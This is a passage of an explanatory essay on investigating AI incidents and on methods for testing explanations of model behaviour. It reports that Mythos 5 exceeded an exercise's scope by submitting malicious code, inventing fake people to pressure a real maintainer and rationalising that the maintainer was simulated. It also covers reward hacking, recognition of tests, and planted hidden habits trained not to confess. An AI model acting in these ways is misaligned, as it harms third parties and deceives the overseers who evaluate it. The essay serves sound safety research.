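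Reward hacking may also have contributed. Anthropic suspects it is the main reason some models push against their sandboxes more than others. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in exploitable environments attacked a simulated copy of the software platform Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On August 4, while Anthropic was still investigating, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed a separate case. The institute had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented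 several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

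As in Anthropic's incidents, some tasks looked impossible, here because a configuration error made certain prompts prohibit the intended route. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so impossibility can't be the whole explanation.

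On October 23, Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, then either let the model continue with simulated tool results or asked it about the maintainer.

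After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. For three of the five, there was no longer a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

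Timing may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to an attack, whereas the institute put its facts in a summary of earlier work, when the attack was about to begin. Anthropic's experiment with scope reminders shows that a few turns of activity can weaken a message. XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped once they had started.

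Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. Human programmers who use such tools keep the same file, so it is hardly evidence either way. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so simple incompetence is an unlikely cause. All of the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite view. The researchers think the bias probably helps the model complete its task, though they regard this as hard to establish.

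### Better training or better recognition of tests?

The institute then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's exercises, which counted a wider range of harmful actions, had produced rates of about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In both sets of tests, the newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5.

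Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training, because the newer Claude models were also much better at recognizing the scenarios as alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterward. The newer models did both more often.

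Anthropic's best evidence is the version of Mythos 5 with extra alignment environments, since most of its earlier training was the same. But Anthropic measured the improvement in simulated audits. Training on deliberately impossible tasks could lower the score either by teaching the model to accept failure or by teaching it to recognize tests of whether it accepts failure.

Anthropic also observed that the newer models were less likely to act harmfully even when they had concluded that their environment was fake. This evidence is also inconclusive, because a model that thinks its environment is fake may still hold back if it suspects that someone is grading its conduct.

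The attack rates can also mislead because they don't show why a model held back. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same reason in the runs where they held back. The newer Claude models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. We would expect that reasoning from a better-trained model, but also from one that writes what the examiner wants to read.

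Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running its two versions of Mythos 5, one with the extra alignment training and one without it, in the same scenarios. It would run each version both normally and with steering that suppresses its recognition of tests. If the gap between the versions remained under steering, the training would have taught restraint, but if the gap closed, recognition of tests would account for most of the improvement.

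### Who investigates the developer?

Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning of every model they tested, but they had no information about how the models were trained, so they could only speculate about causes in training. Anthropic produced most of the evidence against its own July explanation and published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

Anthropic's first answer was nonetheless the one most favorable to its models, and it relied on the weakest method. Its first search, a review of about 141,000 runs, also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Those transcripts included the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August only because it was assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

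The institute also has a stake in the diagnosis. It designed the exercise, allowed internet access and misconfigured some of the prompts, so a diagnosis that stresses the model's alignment draws some attention away from the institute's own mistakes. It therefore helps to have two investigators with different interests, provided the outsider can test the models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the British tests before release, though the institute's October analysis did include Mythos 5.1.

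METR's inquiry is meant to provide a third view. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, which they can extend. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR sample from the models. The institute is sharing its own transcripts with METR too. With this access, METR can repeat the edits and check how the graders classified the results. To test the claim about training, METR would also need the two versions of Mythos 5 and a way to alter their activations, but Anthropic doesn't mention either in its description of the agreement.

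## How can an explanation be checked when the true cause is unknown?

METR can repeat Anthropic's edits and count the attacks again, but nobody can look up why Mythos 5 published its malicious package. Investigators can still test an explanation in three ways. It should predict what the model will do under edits that nobody has tried yet. Methods that would go wrong for different reasons should agree on it. Those methods should also find the right answer in models with a planted cause, which is a motive or habit that researchers trained into the model, because the researchers can then check the answer against what they planted.

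### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction with CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds odd behavior in real conversations and works out what triggers it. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them and writes a yes/no question for recognizing it. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each edited prompt, and another model answers the yes/no question about every response. An independent judge scores how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

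In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short function for generating random numbers, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The explanation was that Gemma had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. If so, the names "upper" and "lower" should also cause the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" should not. Both predictions held.

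This identifies the trigger, which answers only one sense of "why". Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations do not cover the model's internal computation or the training behind it. They also expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score only predictions about edits whose effects they have measured.

They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder finds features in an activation, and the predictor saw a short description of each. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder is a model trained to describe an activation in free text.

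The table shows results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated an edit that mattered above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
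| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues varied how much the predictors could query and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but neither helped.

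The tools' outputs nearly always described both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only 3. Its output sometimes led to wrong predictions. When a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behavior.

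Opus 4.8 judged about three-quarters of the edits correctly from the transcript alone. An explanation that gets three-quarters of its predictions right may therefore add nothing. Investigators need to know what a careful reader would predict without the explanation.

### Does this carry over to serious misconduct?

In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. Most of the behaviors CHIVE found are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a more distinct internal representation of what it is doing, which would give the tools more to find. Developers also tend to concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, which may be more informative than the average case.

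Developers often use these tools to find out what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the two questions are hard to separate. If a tool indicates that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate. Many readings are also taken after the act, when a model may represent what it did as deceptive even if it never intended to deceive.

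The test also favored reading the transcript, because editing the prompt could change every cause in the test. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the summary, adds a comment from one of the researchers on where the tools might do better. A model may refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test without saying so, and it is very hard to build a scenario that offers a chance to kill someone and still looks real. The activations may then be the only evidence available.

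These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work on harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive, and checking them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also want developers to separate what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed, which most case studies in system cards don't do. The same caution applies to the activation evidence about Mythos 5. Steering is different, because CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not alter them, so CHIVE did not test it.

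### Can a model learn to predict itself?

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They gave a model one of its own transcripts and an edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not included. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking a moral question, and this opinion changed the model's answer in half of the cases. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported an influence, so it was right half the time. Afterward it reported 82% of the real influences and wrongly reported one in 9% of the other cases, an accuracy of about 87%. The larger model never reported an influence before training, and afterward it reported only 11% of the real ones. It did better on exam questions with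 hints, where the share of real influences it reported rose from 19% to 45%.

On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Qwen3-8B's record, it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The models' accuracy therefore does not show that they had learned to introspect, and a trained model's statement about itself deserves about as much weight as the opinion of an outsider who has studied its behavior closely.

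Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at reporting whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviors, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits that often did not matter.

### Predictions about motives and beliefs

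Editing a function's parameter names tests whether they trigger the behavior, but to test a motive, investigators have to work out what else a model with that motive would do. *Model Incrimination* did this in six agent environments. It concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts to avoid effort, and found that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when the rival explanations made the result less likely. If laziness makes a result 90% likely and confusion makes it 30% likely, seeing the result triples the odds of laziness over confusion. If confusion makes the same result 85% likely, the odds barely change.

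Failed predictions are harder to interpret. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little after a failure, unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have produced the predicted result if the hypothesis were true. That is reasonable for a single clumsy experiment, but an investigator who excuses every failure this way will never have to give up a hypothesis. It's therefore better to show beforehand that the experiment can detect the predicted effect.

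Sample size matters most when a test is used to show that a belief was absent. *Model Incrimination* argues, with limited confidence because of confounders, that Kimi did not think its shortcuts went against the user's wishes. Part of the evidence was a test in which Kimi chose how its work would be reviewed. Suppose a model that knew it had done wrong would choose the narrow review 20 percentage points more often. With 30 runs in each condition and rates near 50%, a test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about a third of the time. With 300 runs in each, it would almost never miss it.

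More runs would not help if Kimi had misunderstood the choice. Investigators could check for this by giving the same choice to a copy of Kimi that they have told to hide its shortcuts. If that copy doesn't pick the narrow review either, Kimi's failure to pick it is not evidence of what Kimi believed.

### When does agreement count?

Since nobody knows the true cause, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments. Suppose two methods each give a result that is three times as likely if an explanation is true as if it is false. Together, the results multiply the odds that the explanation is true by nine if the methods fail independently, but they provide little more evidence than a single result if the same confounder produced both.

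Reading an agent's chain of thought and asking it afterward why it acted can easily mislead in the same way, because both rely on the model's own account. Editing the prompt can also mislead, but usually for a different reason, such as an unintended change to the task. R1's statements about staying consistent with its earlier self and the effect of changing the note's author therefore support each other better than two interviews with R1 would.

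CHIVE shows that an additional method can add very little. In a subset of the cases, the natural-language autoencoder gave at least one clue supporting the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that did not. These clues alone scored 0.60. Reading the transcript scored 0.77, and adding the clues improved this by only 0.001. An investigator who treated the tool and the transcript as independent evidence would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

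Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in four published cases where researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a model's behavior. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Plausible causes are apparently easy to guess, so a tool provides little confirmation when it suggests an obvious one.

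Two methods can also give conflicting results without either being wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that a model may be "split-brained", with one circuit driving a behavior while another represents disapproval of it. An edit could then show that the model acts to pass a test, while its activations reveal disapproval of cheating. The essay therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behavior across many situations, without assuming that the model has a single coherent will.

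### Practice on planted causes

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or goal, and investigators try to find it. In a 2025 game, teams found that a model was secretly aiming for high scores from the reward model, the system that rates answers during training. Their techniques included inspecting the features from a sparse autoencoder.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained them all not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

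The investigator found the habit 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Steering the target toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the habit from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned the habit from conversations, average success stayed near 34%.

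Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right clue without helping the investigator. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, could not separate the clue from the noise, or failed to turn the clue into a hypothesis. Any test of a tool should therefore include whoever will use it. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, since a company has to decide on one remedy.

Investigators can also train a second model on the suspect model's outputs, a process called distillation, and question the distilled model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried this with 14 of the AuditBench models. They trained a fresh copy of Llama 70B on each model's answers to ordinary chat questions. Under direct questioning, the original models' answers disclosed the habit 22% of the time on average, and the distilled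 models' answers did so 65% of the time. An auditor who didn't know the habit, working from three random answers, identified at least its topic in 78% of attempts with the distilled models and 38% with the originals.

The copies seem to learn the habit more readily than the tendency not to admit it. The gains were much smaller when the copy was the smaller Llama 8B or when the original had the stronger training against confessing. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits, the case that worries them most.

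### Why planted causes may be easier to find

A planted habit, such as using a secret word, often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for active concepts that the conversation gives no reason to expect. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cause of natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, and investigators don't know how it leads to the behavior. This difference may explain why the same kinds of tool succeeded in auditing games but failed on CHIVE.

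Training on a narrow set of examples also leaves other traces in a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after such training and finds that the change in behavior is concentrated in a single direction, which makes it easier to isolate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that such training can damage the model. It compares two models that each express planted false beliefs about baking cakes 71% of the time. On ordinary questions, one answers normally and the other repeats itself. A tool that succeeds on the damaged model may be detecting the damage rather than the planted beliefs.

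The best evidence that it matters how a habit is planted comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained each of 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods in all. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the habits with activation oracles, steering and two methods that translate activations into likely words.

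The same habit was still much easier to find with some training methods than with others. The most realistic method, which mixed the habit into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it at the end, often produced models that were especially hard to interpret. Distilled models were generally even harder. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in large ones, but a high score on one set of planted causes is a poor guide to the score on another.

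Investigators in an auditing game also know that there is something to find, and their task is to identify a persistent habit. After an incident, investigators need to explain why the agent took one particular action, which may have been an ordinary mistake.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a closer match, using two agents that take the same harmful action, one on purpose and one by accident. In a version the researchers tried, each agent has to repay a friend by email address. One has secret instructions to pay an address that differs by a single letter, "thompsom" instead of "thompson". The other repays the friend, and the researchers then change the spelling throughout its record so that it also appears to have paid the wrong address. A good method should incriminate only the first agent. The paper calls this version hacky, and an investigator might notice the altered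 spelling, but the researchers know the cause of a single act because they planted it.

### How many runs, and how many tests?

All of these standards depend on measured rates. If a behavior occurs at rates p₁ and p₂ in two versions of a prompt, with n independent runs of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

When both rates are near 50%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 30 runs per version and about 8 points with 300.

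CHIVE needs only 30 responses because it counts an edit as mattering only if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points. Near a rate of 50%, an edit with no effect would reach that threshold by chance about once in 7,000 tests. CHIVE's evidence that an edit did not matter is weaker, because it counts an edit as irrelevant if the measured change is at most 15 points. An edit that truly lowered the rate from 65% to 35% would meet that criterion about 11% of the time.

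CHIVE also leaves out effects between 15 and 50 points, which would include the strongest single edit in the funding-email study, which lowered Kimi's warnings by 30 points. CHIVE is therefore best suited to behavior with one dominant cause, and testing misconduct with several motives takes more runs.

Testing many edits creates a different problem. If none of 15 edits has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

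1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

Comparing all 15 edits with the same original runs lowers this to about 36%, because the tests are no longer independent. But if the count in the original runs is high by chance, many edits can look effective at once, so the original prompt should be run more times than any single edit.

Investigators who test 15 edits can require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% threshold by 15 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but with 30 runs per version it raises the difference needed from about 25 percentage points to about 38. Alternatively, they can use the first round to pick the most promising edit, then test it again with fresh runs of both versions. If no edit works, the chance that at least one passes the first round and the best one also passes the second is about 3%. The fresh runs also give a fairer estimate of the effect, as they do for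 the top-scoring sentences in resampling.

For this to work, investigators have to fix their predictions before the second round. They should write down the edit, the direction and rough size of the expected change, the grading question, the number of runs, and the result that would count against their explanation. Without a fixed number of runs, they may be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

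Rerunning the same text shows only that its effect was not due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues also had an agent write each edit again from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and about 90% of the results held up. The rest may have depended on the exact wording of the original edit. Even 300 runs of one scenario can't show whether an explanation holds in another.

### When the judge is a model

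Nearly all of these counts come from a language model that reads each run and decides whether the behavior occurred. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real cases that the judge recognizes, and f the share of innocent runs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

sp + f(1 − p).

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 for both versions of a prompt, a true difference of 40 points is measured as 32. This error is fairly harmless because it only makes the effect look smaller. The error is worse if the edit changes the judge's accuracy. Suppose the true rate is 50% in both versions, but the edited prompt makes innocent runs look more suspicious, raising f from 0.1 to 0.3. The measured rate then rises from 50% to 60%, although the edit didn't change the true rate. With 300 runs per version, this false effect would look statistically significant.

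CHIVE partly guards against this by fixing the grading question before testing any edit and by hiding the result from the model that describes each edit for the predictors. For the evaluation data, it also averages five scores from the judge that reviews the explanations, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The judge and the investigator were the same model, Opus 4.6, so they may have missed the same problems. A judge from another developer would be more independent.

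People should also grade a random sample of runs from each version without knowing which version they are reading. This gives an estimate of s and f for each prompt, and investigators can then correct the measured rate m with

p = (m − f)/(s − f).

In the example, (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) gives back the true 50%.

A control model without the suspected motive can reveal errors that a sample of suspicious runs would miss. Prasanna and colleagues ran their whole procedure on a model with no planted habit and had the judge look for each of the 14 habits anyway. The highest rate of apparent confessions at any point in training was at most 1.5% for 12 of the habits, but 16.5% for self-promotion and for encouraging emotional attachment. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the model often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, and the judge counted this as a confession.
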